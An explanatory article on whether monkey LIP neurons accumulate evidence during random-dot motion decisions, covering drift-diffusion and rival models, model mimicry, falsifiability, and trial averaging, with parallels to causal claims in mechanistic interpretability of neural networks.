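# The debate over evidence accumulation in the brain and its lessons for mechanistic claims about AI

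## The accumulation account of decisions and three claims it makes

Evidence accumulation, also called integration, means adding up successive noisy samples of evidence to reach a decision. Psychologists have long used the idea to explain how quickly and accurately people make simple judgements. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have also used it to explain the firing of neurons in monkeys that judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. Many of those neurons are in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal cortex that helps select where to look. *A conflict between spatial selection and evidence accumulation in area LIP* describes the LIP recordings as some of the main experimental support for the most common family of models of choices and reaction times.

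Researchers dispute whether single neurons add up evidence gradually, whether other models fit the same data equally well, and whether a monkey needs LIP to make the decision.

People who study artificial neural networks now make claims of the same form. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Engineers can read and change every number inside a network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. But going from "the network behaves as if it computed this" to "the network computes this" still requires the kind of inference that neuroscientists have argued over for three decades.

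### The random-dot task

A monkey fixes its gaze on a spot in the middle of a screen. Two targets appear, for instance on the left and right, followed by a patch of flickering dots. Some of the dots move together towards one of the targets, while the rest vanish and reappear at random places. The monkey answers by moving its eyes to the target in the direction of the common motion, and gets a drink if it is correct. The difficulty depends on the coherence, or motion strength, which is the percentage of dots that move together. At 0% coherence there is no correct answer, and the experimenters reward half the trials regardless of the monkey's choice.

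In *Motion perception*, Shadlen and Newsome (1996) showed the dots for two seconds and then made the monkey wait another half to one second before it could respond. In the reaction-time version, the monkey may answer as soon as it is ready, so the experimenter also learns roughly when the decision ended. *BioE332 Lecture 2* (Boahen, 2013) reproduces the behavioural results of the best-known experiment of this kind, which Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen published in 2002. The share of correct choices below is calculated from the trial counts for both targets, while the times are means for choices of only one target.

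| Motion strength | Correct choices | Reaction time, correct | Reaction time, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no right answer | 824 ms (all trials) | – |
| 3.2% | 64% | 795 ms | 819 ms |
| 6.4% | 78% | 759 ms | 838 ms |
| 12.8% | 94% | 672 ms | 777 ms |
| 25.6% | over 99% | 532 ms | 539 ms (one trial) |
| 51.2% | 100% | 409 ms | – |

The monkeys are slower and less accurate when the motion is weak, which accumulation could explain. The coherent motion is scattered at random through the viewing period, so any single instant of a weak display carries little information, and an observer who pools many instants will do better than one who relies on a few.

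### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model puts this reasoning into an equation. Let x stand for the decision variable, the running total that, under the model, determines both the choice and the reaction time. In each short interval dt the total changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

Here v is the drift, the average evidence per unit of time. The term dW is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance dt, and s sets the size of this noise. The total x starts at zero, halfway between a bound at +a for "right" and a bound at −a for "left". The process stops when x reaches either bound. The bound it reaches determines the choice, and the time it takes to get there is the decision time. The measured reaction time is longer because it also includes the time needed for the visual system to register the dots and the motor system to launch the eye movement.

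For rightward motion the drift is positive, and with constant drift and bounds the two results have exact forms:

probability of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. Take s = 1 and a = 1, in arbitrary units. A drift of 1 gives 88% correct choices and a mean decision time of 0.76. With a drift of 3 the total runs almost straight to the correct bound, which gives more than 99% correct and a time of 0.33. As the drift shrinks to nothing, accuracy falls to 50% and the mean time rises to 1, because only noise is left to carry the total to a bound. The distance to the bound works differently. Doubling it to 2 while the drift stays at 1 raises accuracy to 98% but lengthens the mean time to 1.93. A single mechanism thus accounts for two measurements at once, and for the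 trade between them.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Drift Diffusion Model* adds that the model explains why some reaction times are very long, because on some trials noise keeps the total from reaching either bound for a long time. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues describe the model as an implementation of the statistically optimal procedure for choosing between two alternatives, meaning that no other procedure is more accurate at a given speed or faster at a given accuracy. That gives some reason to expect evolution or training to produce something like it, but it doesn't show that brains use this procedure.

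### Why researchers read LIP as the accumulator

Before neuroscientists turned to LIP, they had a good candidate for the accumulator's input in this task. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex, fire in response to motion in a preferred direction. Shadlen and Newsome summarise earlier experiments from the same laboratory in which inactivating MT impaired the monkeys' performance, and electrically stimulating a cluster of MT neurons biased their choices towards the neurons' preferred direction. But MT activity fluctuates with the moving dots and does not add up the evidence over time, so some other part of the brain has to do so.

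LIP was a plausible place to look because it receives direct input from MT and sends output to two structures that drive eye movements. Many LIP neurons also keep firing while a monkey waits to look at a remembered location, as they would if they stored information. Each of these neurons responds most to targets in one part of the visual field, called its response field. The experimenters therefore placed one target inside the response field of the neuron they were recording and the other well outside it. A decision for the inside target should then raise the neuron's firing rate, and a decision for the other should lower it or leave it unchanged.

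In 1996 Shadlen and Newsome reported this pattern in 47 neurons, which they had selected for showing some ability to predict the choice. Most of their argument was aimed at ruling out two less interesting explanations. A purely visual signal could not explain the result, because firing predicted the choice even at 0% coherence, where nothing in the stimulus distinguished the trials. A purely motor signal should have been the same for every eye movement to the same target, but firing predicted the choice sooner and more reliably when the motion was strong. At 6.4% coherence, where the monkeys were right 68% of the time, the average firing rates for the two choices were also closer on error trials than on correct ones, although the eye movements were the same.

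In a later, larger study, *Neural Basis of a Perceptual Decision in the Parietal Cortex (Area LIP)*, Shadlen and Newsome (2001) recorded 104 neurons. The main rise and fall in the average firing rates began about 175 milliseconds after the dots appeared, and stronger motion produced larger and earlier changes. By the time of the eye movement, the averages for choices of the same target were nearly identical at all motion strengths. In the 45 neurons they tested for this, small differences in the eye movements, such as speed and latency, could not explain the effect of motion strength. That effect was modest, at about 4 extra spikes per second between the weakest and the strongest motion towards the response field.

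In both studies, the monkey had to keep watching and then wait before responding, so the time at which it decided is mostly unknown. Roitman and Shadlen's reaction-time experiment, which recorded from 54 LIP neurons, provided this missing information. Mazurek, Roitman and colleagues (2003) describe the two features that made these recordings influential in *A Role for Neural Integrators in Perceptual Decision Making*. Average firing rates climbed faster when the motion was stronger, and they reached a common level before eye movements into the response field, however fast they had climbed. A running total that stops at a fixed bound would behave this way.

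Mazurek and colleagues then simulated the whole chain. Two pools of model MT neurons signal rightward and leftward motion. Two pools of model LIP neurons add up the difference between these signals over time, one in favour of each choice, and the first LIP pool to reach 55 spikes per second determines the choice. Non-decision delays add about 300 milliseconds. The modellers fitted only the height of this threshold to behaviour, using only the monkeys' overall accuracy of about 80%. The model could therefore have failed to match the mean reaction times on correct trials, but it matched them closely at every motion strength. Its match to the LIP recordings is weaker evidence, because the modellers chose the baseline and scale of the LIP responses to mimic the real neurons. The model also explains why the average LIP responses meet at a common level only before choices of the target in the response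 field. On the other trials, the opposing pool ends the decision.

### Behavioural, representation and causal claims

"The monkey decides by accumulating evidence in LIP" is one sentence, but it contains at least three claims, and different experiments bear on each.

The behavioural claim is that the system's outputs are what they would be if it ran the proposed algorithm. Here the outputs are eye movements and their timing, and the table above gives the relevant kind of evidence. The claim fits correct trials well but needs amendment for errors. The monkeys were slower when they were wrong, whereas the simulation by Mazurek and colleagues made errors faster than correct choices, and the simple drift-diffusion model gives both the same mean time. Mazurek and colleagues suggest letting the effective strength of the evidence vary from trial to trial. Even if this change worked perfectly, the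 behavioural claim would not establish where in the brain a running total exists, or whether one exists at all.

The representation claim is that some internal signal tracks a quantity in the proposed algorithm. The LIP recordings are good evidence that average firing there rises and falls roughly as a decision variable should. It is harder to settle which quantity the signal tracks. In the usual task, a single eye movement reports both that the monkey has finished deciding and what it has decided, so the evidence and the plan to move the eyes build up together. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* describes a task that separates the two reports, in which the monkey first looks at a neutral target to end the decision and then looks at one of two others to report the direction. Huk and Meister (2012), in *Neural correlates and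 neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, make the general point that finding a neural correlate of a psychological process leaves open which computation the neurons perform.

The causal claim is that the system uses that signal to produce its output. In 1996 Shadlen and Newsome said explicitly that they had no evidence for this. They did not propose that LIP forms the decision, and they allowed that it might merely follow signals from elsewhere. In 2003 Mazurek and colleagues still could not say whether LIP does the integration or receives the result from another area. A signal can track a process without affecting it, just as a scoreboard shows the exact score of a match but cutting its power does not change the score.

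The natural way to test the causal claim is to interfere with the brain. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, passed weak electrical current into clusters of LIP neurons during the reaction-time task. The monkeys chose the target in those neurons' response field more often, and the speed of their choices also changed. So activity in LIP can influence the decision. But stimulation could have this effect even if the decision does not normally depend on LIP, and experiments that silenced LIP have given conflicting results.

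Showing that an area plays a causal role in a decision also does not establish that it accumulates evidence. Earlier experiments demonstrated a causal role for MT about as well as any have in this task, since both inactivating and stimulating it changed the monkeys' choices. Yet MT does not keep a running total of the evidence. A demonstration that LIP affects the decision would therefore not by itself show that LIP accumulates evidence.

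### Model mimicry and identifiability

Model mimicry occurs when two models with different internal workings produce the same or nearly the same data. Mazurek and colleagues discuss a rival to accumulation in which the monkey keeps no running total of the evidence. It watches until a single extreme sample arrives and then answers based on that sample alone. Stronger motion produces extreme samples sooner, and they more often point in the right direction. Accuracy and speed therefore both improve with motion strength, as they do under accumulation, so this general pattern in the behaviour cannot be used to distinguish the two models.

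Models can also mimic each other because they are mathematically related. Bogacz and colleagues analysed six models of two-choice decisions and showed that all but one reduce to the drift-diffusion model. When models are related in this way, if one fits the data well, the others also fit well under suitable settings, even where their diagrams of interacting units look quite different.

A mechanism is identifiable when the available data are compatible with only one candidate, and more kinds of measurement can exclude more candidates. Mazurek and colleagues held that the gradual rise of activity in LIP counted against the extreme-sample rule, which does not require a gradually growing signal. They also recognized that this argument had a gap, because a smooth ramp in the average could come from neurons whose activity changes in an abrupt step at a different time on each trial. Zylberberg and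 Shadlen (2016) respond to a later analysis that found such steps in LIP.

Behaviour cannot determine all three of v, s and a in the drift-diffusion equation, because multiplying them by the same number changes neither the choices nor the times, as the two formulas above confirm. This failure of identification is harmless, since it concerns only the unit in which evidence is measured. The extreme-sample rule is a different case, because it and accumulation describe different processes in the brain and would predict different results if someone interfered with the process halfway through a decision.

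### The same three claims about an artificial network

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes afresh for each input, and they are the nearest equivalent of firing rates. A feature is a direction or unit in these activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input or output, such as the language of a text. Sharkey and colleagues report that individual units often seem to respond to several things, so researchers look for directions as well as single units.

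A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a task. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of induction heads, components that help a language model continue a repeating sequence. Given the letters ABABA, they find the letter that came after an earlier A, which helps the model predict B.

Researchers have tools for reading a network's activations and tools for changing them. A probe is a small model, often linear, trained to recover a chosen property from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from many candidate features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers don't have to name the properties in advance. Ablation removes or silences a component to see how the output changes, and activation patching copies activations from one run of the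 network into another.

The claim "this circuit does addition" could be made about a network that adds on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The behavioural claim is that the network gives the same answers as an adding procedure. But several procedures give identical answers, so correct answers alone can't show which one the network uses. It might carry digits, as a person might, or it might have memorised all 144 pairs of hours. It might also treat each number as an angle and add by rotation, so that nine twelfths of a turn followed by five twelfths ends at two twelfths. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned this clock-like addition by a method based on Fourier transforms, which describe numbers in terms of waves and hence of angles. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

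The representation claim might be that certain activations hold the first number as an angle, and a probe that recovers the angle from them would support it. The causal claim is that the network uses those activations to get its answer. To test it, a researcher could run the network on 3 + 5, copy those activations into a run on 9 + 5, and change nothing else. If the activations supply the first number, the answer should change from 2 to 8. If the answer stays at 2, the probe has recovered an angle that is present in the activations but that the network does not rely on, at least not there.

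Researchers in the field do not always use terms that distinguish these claims. Saphra and Wiegreffe separate a narrow technical sense of "mechanistic", which requires a causal account of how intermediate activity produces the output, from a broad sense that covers any description of a model's internals. They observe that much research has moved to the broad sense and rarely mentions causality, and that work with probes and sparse autoencoders often lacks causal grounding. Some researchers ask for more than the narrow sense requires and want a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, induction heads are only part of the path, since someone would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern. The simulation by Mazurek and colleagues would also fall short, because although it runs from the dots to the eye movement, it does not explain how real neurons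 add, subtract or compare a total with a threshold.

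## Choices and reaction times: several models fit the same behaviour

The extreme-sample rule that Mazurek and colleagues discussed is one of several ways to decide without keeping a full running total. But when accuracy rises with viewing time, or answers come faster when the evidence is strong, experimenters have often concluded that their subjects integrate evidence. Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues simulated observers who do not integrate at all and found that these observers' choices and reaction times show most of the same signs (*Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, 2020).

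### Deciding without a full running total

A snapshot observer takes one sample of the evidence at a random moment and answers left or right according to that sample. An extrema detector follows the extreme-sample rule and discards every sample that falls short of its threshold. Both need a further rule for trials on which the stimulus ends before they have a usable sample, and in the main versions that Stine and colleagues simulated, they guess.

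Paul Cisek and colleagues proposed a third rival, urgency gating, in 2009. As *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* explains, the observer in this model keeps only a short-lived average of the evidence, multiplies it by the time that has passed, and answers when the product reaches a bound. Writing E(t) for the short-lived average and a for the bound, the observer answers when

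|E(t)| × t ≥ a, which is the same as |E(t)| ≥ a/t

The growing urge to respond therefore has the same effect as a bound that falls over time. The short-lived average is a leaky integrator, in which old evidence fades. Its time constant is how long a piece of evidence takes to lose about 63% of its influence. Urgency gating differs from a leaky integrator with a falling bound mainly in having a shorter time constant.

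If the evidence has a constant strength v, E(t) soon settles near v and the product grows as v × t. The running total of a perfect integrator also grows, on average, as v × t. An experimenter can separate the two models by changing the evidence during the trial, for instance by adding a burst of motion at the start. In a perfect integrator, the burst adds a fixed amount to the total, and that amount remains until the decision. If E(t) has a time constant of a tenth of a second, less than 1% of the burst's effect on it remains half a second after the burst ends.

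### How a free parameter hides the difference

Suppose each sample of evidence has a mean of 0.1 in favour of the correct answer and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of n independent samples has a mean of 0.1n and a standard deviation of √n, so an observer who adds the samples and answers by the sign of the sum is correct with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 20 samples this is Φ(0.447), or about 67%.

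A snapshot observer with the same eyesight would score only Φ(0.1), or 54%. But an experimenter usually can't measure how clear each sample is to the observer, so a modeller may assume the observer is more sensitive. With 4.5 times the sensitivity, each sample has a mean of 0.45 against the same noise, and the snapshot observer also scores 67%. If every trial has 20 samples, the experimenter can't tell the two observers apart by their accuracy.

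Doubling the trial to 40 samples raises the integrator's score to 74%, while the snapshot observer's stays at 67%. Until the experiment varied the duration, the two models could produce the same score because sensitivity was a free parameter.

A second free parameter can hide it again. Suppose the snapshot observer has 6.3 times the integrator's sensitivity and takes its one sample from the first 20 samples of the stimulus on 73% of trials, and from the next 20 on the rest. When the stimulus stops after 20 samples, the observer has to guess on 27% of trials and scores 67%. When the stimulus lasts for 40 samples, it never has to guess and scores 74%. An extrema detector with 2.6 times the integrator's sensitivity and a threshold of 2.04 standard deviations gets the same two scores. It does better on longer trials because they give it more chances to encounter an extreme sample.

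| Samples shown | Integrator | Snapshot, never guesses | Snapshot, sometimes guesses | Extrema detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 40 | 74% | 67% | 74% | 74% |
| 80 | 81% | 67% | 74% | 77% |
| 160 | 90% | 67% | 74% | 78% |

The observers' accuracy differs again on the longer trials in the last two rows, but only because this integrator has no bound and uses every sample. A real subject might integrate up to a bound and ignore later samples. Accuracy would then level off too, so a plateau alone is poor evidence against integration.

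### Which task designs separate the strategies

Stine and colleagues examined the three most common designs. In a fixed-duration task, experimenters often test for integration by measuring which moments of the stimulus influence the choice. In the simulations, the team added a 100-millisecond pulse of extra evidence at a random time within a one-second stimulus and measured how strongly it affected choices at each time. The resulting curve is called a psychophysical kernel. A perfect integrator weights every moment equally, so its kernel is flat. But a snapshot observer that is equally likely to sample at any time also has a flat kernel, although it uses only one moment on each trial. An extrema detector should give slightly more weight to early moments, but when extreme samples are rare, this effect is barely detectable even with tens of thousands of trials.

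In a variable-duration task, sensitivity grows with the square root of viewing time if integration is perfect. The simulated extrema detectors and snapshot observers also improved with time, because they guessed less often. When Stine and colleagues fitted an integration model to the choices of an extrema detector, it matched them so closely that someone who had tried no other model could easily have accepted it. The true model still scored 70 points better on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. They treat a difference of 10 points as strong support.

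Much of the mimicry depends on the guessing rule. If the models use the last sample instead of guessing, the snapshot observer's accuracy no longer improves with duration, and the extrema detector's accuracy still improves, but more slowly.

The reaction-time task rules out the simple snapshot observer, whose sampling time does not depend on motion strength. It does not rule out extrema detection, which also takes longer when the motion is weak. Stine and colleagues simulated reaction times from an extrema detector, fitted both the integration and extrema-detection models to the means, and used the fits to predict accuracy. Both models predicted it very well. Predicting one measure from the other, as Mazurek and colleagues did, is therefore a weaker test of integration than it seems, unless something else fixes the observer's sensitivity.

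More data help distinguish the models if the modeller compares the full distributions of reaction times. Stine and colleagues simulated 600 experiments, half with each strategy. With 10 trials per motion strength, 181 of 200 experiments did not strongly support either model. With 100 trials this fell to 63 of 200, and with 1,000 trials all but one experiment strongly supported the correct model.

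The two models also need different sensitivities and non-decision times to fit the same behaviour. Extrema detection discards most of the evidence, so it needs a higher sensitivity to reach the same accuracy. It also implies quicker decisions, so it needs another 50 to 150 milliseconds of non-decision time for seeing the dots and moving the eyes. Stine and colleagues designed an experiment to constrain both quantities. Six people judged moving dots in reaction-time blocks and in variable-duration blocks, and each model had to explain both with a single sensitivity. In another test, all the dots moved together, and the participants answered as fast as they could without making mistakes. Since that decision takes almost no time, the test gave a direct estimate of each person's non-decision time, which ranged from 326 to 420 milliseconds.

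With these constraints, extrema detection failed at least one test for every participant. It needed four to seven times as much sensitivity as integration, and still fitted the mean reaction times worse for all six people. Integration did well on every test for three participants, and none of the models explained the data from a fourth. For the other two, a leaky integrator with a time constant of about 0.8 seconds explained the data better than a perfect one. Extrema detection had predicted these two participants' choices better than perfect integration did, so relying on that test alone would have led researchers to the wrong strategy.

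### Experiments that control every sample

In the random-dot task, the experimenter sets the average motion but usually not the strength of the evidence at each moment. Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, analysed tasks in which the experimenters chose the strength of every sample. This limits the free parameter in the worked example, because a snapshot observer, however sensitive, has only the information in its one sample, and that sample will sometimes favour the wrong choice.

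| Subjects | What they judged | Samples per trial | Trials per subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 monkeys | net direction of motion | 7 pulses of about 150 ms | 72,137 and 33,416 |
| 9 people | overall tilt of a series of gratings | 5 to 10 gratings of 100 ms | 480 |
| 5 rats | which of two speakers was louder | 10 or 20 sounds of 50 ms | about 42,000 to 78,000 |

Integration gave the better fit in all three species. Hyafil and colleagues acknowledge that part of this success was nearly automatic. Their integration model could give each position in the sequence any weight, so it was almost certain to match the subjects' psychophysical kernels. The further tests are more informative than this match.

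One test compares each subject's accuracy with the best score a rival strategy could achieve at any level of sensitivity. Eight of the nine people scored above the maximum for a snapshot observer, who uses only one sample, and six scored above the maximum for extrema detection. One of the monkeys also scored above the snapshot maximum.

Another test uses trials on which the strongest sample disagrees with the total. If six pulses each favour "right" by 2 units and one favours "left" by 7, the total favours "right" by 5, but an extrema detector will tend to answer "left". The two monkeys had 1,865 and 1,831 trials with this kind of disagreement, and both more often chose the side that the total favoured. The people and the rats did too.

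Hyafil and colleagues also divided each of the monkeys' trials into its first three pulses and its last four. Suppose the early pulses strongly favour "right" and the later ones cancel out. A subject who adds the two parts will almost always answer "right", while one who attends to only one part, picked at random, will do so about 75% of the time, because the early part always leads to "right" and the late part does so half the time. Over the full range of early and late evidence, one monkey's choices closely followed the sum. The other monkey's choices also departed from the one-part pattern, but matched pure addition less clearly.

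One test did not distinguish integration from extrema detection. Hyafil and colleagues had expected a sample's influence to grow in proportion to its strength under integration, and weak samples to have almost no influence under extrema detection. But when they simulated the fitted extrema detection model, weak samples also had influence in proportion to their strength, because the model had so much internal noise that even weak samples often crossed the threshold. Without the simulation, they might have counted the monkeys' proportional weighting as evidence against extrema detection.

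The two studies are good evidence that people and animals combine evidence over time, at least in tasks that reward it, but they don't single out the drift-diffusion model. Hyafil and colleagues tested a weighted sum, which approximates many kinds of integration, including leaky ones. The weighted sum also leaves open whether the subject stops accumulating evidence when it reaches a bound.

### Urgency and falling bounds

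Urgency gating needs its own tests because it describes an observer with a short memory and a growing urge to respond, which neither extrema detection nor snapshot models do. Cisek and colleagues found that their urgency-gating model accounted for behaviour in a task with changing evidence, while the bounded integrators they tried did not, in effect because those integrators retained old evidence for too long.

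Later work has supported both sides. In the tokens task, tokens jump one at a time from a central circle into one of two others, and the player predicts which will end up with more. Ferrucci, Genovesio and Marcos (2021), in *The importance of urgency in decision making based on dynamic information*, note that research with this task favoured urgency over accumulation. They suggest this may be because the information has no noise and stays on the screen, so a player gains little by storing it. Evans, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *The computations that support simple decision-making*, compared urgency gating directly with the diffusion model, and their results favoured accumulation with little loss of old evidence. Hyafil and colleagues also point out that early evidence still affects decisions that subjects make much later in a trial, which is hard to explain if memory is very short.

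The leaky participants in the experiment by Stine and colleagues suggest that behaviour may fall between the two theories. A time constant of 0.8 seconds is far from perfect memory but much longer than urgency gating assumes. The best time constant may also depend on the task, since old evidence is useful while the source is steady but misleading once the source has changed.

A subject could also remember all the evidence but need less of it to decide as time passes. *Of monkeys and men* describes two ways to model this. The bounds can move inward during the trial, or a growing urgency signal can multiply the accumulated evidence. This kind of urgency signal does not imply that the subject forgets evidence.

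The simple drift-diffusion model doesn't predict the monkeys' slow errors. Falling bounds would explain them, because late decisions would rest on less evidence and so be wrong more often. Mazurek and colleagues suggested that the strength of the evidence varies between trials, which also produces slow errors, because trials with weak evidence are both slower and less accurate. At least two changes to the model can therefore account for the slow errors, but they describe different decision processes. The subject may lower its standard during the trial, or the standard may stay fixed while the quality of the evidence varies between trials.

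Guy Hawkins and colleagues tested the case for falling bounds in *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (2015). They note that the standard model, which has fixed bounds, had fitted data from dozens of kinds of decision for nearly fifty years without systematic misfit. Their comparison generally supported fixed bounds for people, with more support for falling bounds in monkeys. Differences in training could explain this, since monkeys in these experiments practise for far longer and have to earn each drink.

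Brain recordings give falling bounds more support. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* describes a later experiment by Timothy Hanks and colleagues in which the firing of LIP neurons contained a rising component that did not depend on the evidence. This component appeared for both choices and rose more steeply when the monkeys were under pressure to answer quickly. Adding it to both totals brings each closer to its bound, which has the same effect as lowering the bounds. But this argument assumes that LIP firing reflects the decision variable, so it isn't independent evidence for that assumption.

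According to *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, a model with the wrong bound can make it seem that people choosing between options of different value adjust how they decide to suit the options in front of them, and the same pitfalls apply to perceptual decisions. In random-dot tasks with deadlines, a model whose bounds fell in the same way in every condition captured performance.

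### Whether the models can fit any data

Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) made a more general criticism in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*. These models usually let some quantities vary from trial to trial, including the rate at which the total grows. Modellers nearly always assume a particular distribution for the rate, such as a Gaussian. Jones and Dzhafarov proved that without such an assumption, the models can match any pattern of choices and response times exactly.

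A simple version of the argument uses a drift-diffusion model with bounds at +1 ("right") and −1 ("left") and almost no noise within a trial. A drift of 2 takes the total to the upper bound in half a second, and a drift of −1.25 takes it to the lower bound in 0.8 seconds. If 30% of a person's answers are "right" after half a second of deciding, the model can match them with a drift of 2 on 30% of trials. If another 10% are "left" after 0.8 seconds, it can match those with a drift of −1.25 on 10% of trials, and so on for the remaining answers. The method would work even for absurd data, such as decision times that are always either exactly one second or exactly three.

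Jones and Dzhafarov proved the same for the linear ballistic accumulator, a model in which a separate total for each option rises in a straight line and the first to reach a threshold determines the choice. They concluded that the predictive content of both models comes from the assumed distributions, which most researchers had regarded as technical details, rather than from the models' structure.

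Jones and Dzhafarov found that specifying which parameters an experimental change may affect does not restrict the models, with one exception. The exception is the rule that instructions to hurry may lower the bound but must leave the growth rate (drift) unchanged. They consider this rule theoretically questionable.

Andrew Heathcote, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Scott Brown replied in *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014). They argued that an infinitely flexible model can fit everything, and that this is why nobody had proposed one in more than half a century of research. They also rejected the conclusion that existing models owe their success to their distributional assumptions. Philip Smith, Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon objected that the proof for the diffusion model allows the noise within a trial to shrink almost to nothing. They argued that the resulting model describes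 deterministic growth and is no longer a diffusion model.

These replies defend the models that researchers use in practice, which can fail and sometimes do. They don't fully remove the problem of inferring a mechanism, because each fit tests the mechanism and the distributions together. If a model fits poorly, a modeller can change the distributions and keep the mechanism.

Jones (2021), in *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, examined how flexible the models remain under tighter restrictions. The distribution of growth rates could have only one peak, speed instructions could not affect it, and the noise within a trial could not vanish. Jones tested whether the models still needed variation in the starting point of the total, which many researchers had thought essential for fitting real data. Jones showed that a linear ballistic accumulator without this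 variation can match the standard one exactly if its growth rates have a suitable distribution. In simulations based on real data, a diffusion model without it closely mimicked the standard diffusion model, with noise just as strong. So it may be impossible to tell from behaviour whether the starting point varies, even under restrictions like those the critics wanted.

Another response is to remove the models' flexible parts. In *Sequential sampling models without random between-trial variability*, Tillman, Van Zandt and Logan (2020) built a model in which noisy accumulators race one another and no parameters vary at random between trials. They argue that such variation adds complexity without explaining how the data arise. Models of this type lack the flexibility that Jones and Dzhafarov's proof depends on, so a good fit to the data is stronger evidence for their structure.

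### What researchers can still conclude from a fit

Many psychologists use these models to ask whether, for example, older people answer more slowly because they process information less well or because they are more cautious. That question may have a stable answer even if the exact mechanism is uncertain. In 2011, Donkin, Brown, Heathcote and Wagenmakers tested whether the diffusion model and the linear ballistic accumulator lead to the same conclusions. *Diffusion versus linear ballistic accumulation*, by Heathcote and Hayes, describes these two as the least similar of the comprehensive models from the two main classes. In simulations, they led to the same conclusions about changes in the rate of accumulation and in non-decision time, but to different conclusions about changes in caution. With real data, their conclusions about caution also tended to agree closely.

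*The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* reports a larger, blinded test. Seventeen teams analysed the same 14 data sets, each with two conditions, and had to infer which aspect of the participants' behaviour the organisers had manipulated. The teams chose their own models and methods, and reached broadly similar conclusions, although their choices made some difference. Many of the simpler methods were as accurate as the complex ones.

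This is good evidence that researchers can use the models to detect a change in caution or in the ease of a task. It is much weaker evidence about mechanism, since different models could all pass the same test. The organisers could also check the answers against what they had manipulated, but nobody can check in this way whether a person integrates evidence.

Even the psychological conclusions depend on people in different groups or conditions using the same general strategy. When Stine and colleagues fitted an integration model to data from a simulated extrema detector, they underestimated the detector's sensitivity and non-decision time. If patients in a clinical study relied on extreme samples while healthy volunteers integrated, the fitted parameters could suggest that the patients saw the stimulus less clearly, even if both groups saw it equally well.

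## Averaged firing rates and what averaging hides

Several decision processes fit the same choices and reaction times, so the claim that a monkey's brain keeps a running total of evidence depends heavily on recordings from LIP. The well-known ramps in firing rate in those recordings are averages over many trials, and usually over many neurons, so the firing rate on any one trial may look nothing like them.

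### Why physiologists average

An electrode picks up spikes, which are brief and nearly identical. Researchers have to infer the firing rate from them, and a single trial provides little data. A neuron that fires at 30 spikes per second produces an average of 1.8 spikes in a 60-millisecond window. If it is a Poisson neuron, whose chance of firing at any instant depends only on its current rate and not on its earlier spikes, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of the mean, or 1.34 spikes. One window on one trial therefore gives the rate with an error of about 22 spikes per second, which would hide a rise from 30 to 40. Averaging over 100 trials cuts the error to about 2.

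Averaging across trials works well if the neuron has the same underlying rate on every trial and only the spiking noise differs. Under the accumulation account, the underlying rate also varies, because the running total takes a different random path each time. Zylberberg and Shadlen explain that averaging reveals the steady drift but suppresses the random part, which is the hallmark of diffusion.

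Tlaie, Shapcott and colleagues (2024), in *What does the mean mean?*, propose a test of whether averages represent single trials. If they do, activity on a trial should resemble the average for its own condition more than the average for another, and the closer the resemblance, the more likely the animal should be to respond correctly. Both predictions largely held when mice detected direct stimulation of their own cortex, but neither held when mice compared the contrast of two patterns. The test summarises each neuron's activity over a single window of half a second or less, so even if both predictions clearly held, it would not show whether the firing rate ramped or stepped within the trial.

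### How jumps average to a ramp

Consider a neuron that fires at 30 spikes per second when the motion starts and jumps once to 40. The jump is equally likely to come at any time in the next 500 milliseconds. After t milliseconds, the neuron has jumped on a fraction p = t/500 of the trials, so

mean rate = 30(1 − p) + 40p = 30 + 10p

The average is a perfectly straight ramp from 30 to 40, although the neuron never fires at any rate in between. The variance of the rate across trials is

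variance = 10² × p(1 − p)

The variance across trials rises to 25 at 250 milliseconds, when half the trials are at 30 and half at 40, and falls back to 0 once the neuron has jumped on every trial. The variance of a diffusion process without bounds keeps growing linearly, so here we can use the variance to distinguish two models that we can't tell apart by their means.

It fails to do so if the jumps can go either way. Let the neuron jump to 40 on half the trials and to 20 on the other half, with the same spread of jump times. Write X(t) for the rate minus 30. Before the jump X is 0, and afterwards it is +10 or −10 with equal chance, so its mean is always 0 and the averaged rate is flat. Its square is 100 on the fraction of trials where the jump has happened, which gives

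variance = 100p = t/5

For the correlation, take an earlier time t₁ and a later time t₂. If the neuron has jumped by t₁, X has the same value at both times and the product of the two values is 100. If it hasn't, X(t₁) is 0 and so is the product. The covariance is therefore 100 × t₁/500 = t₁/5, and

correlation = (t₁/5) / √(t₁/5 × t₂/5) = √(t₁/t₂)

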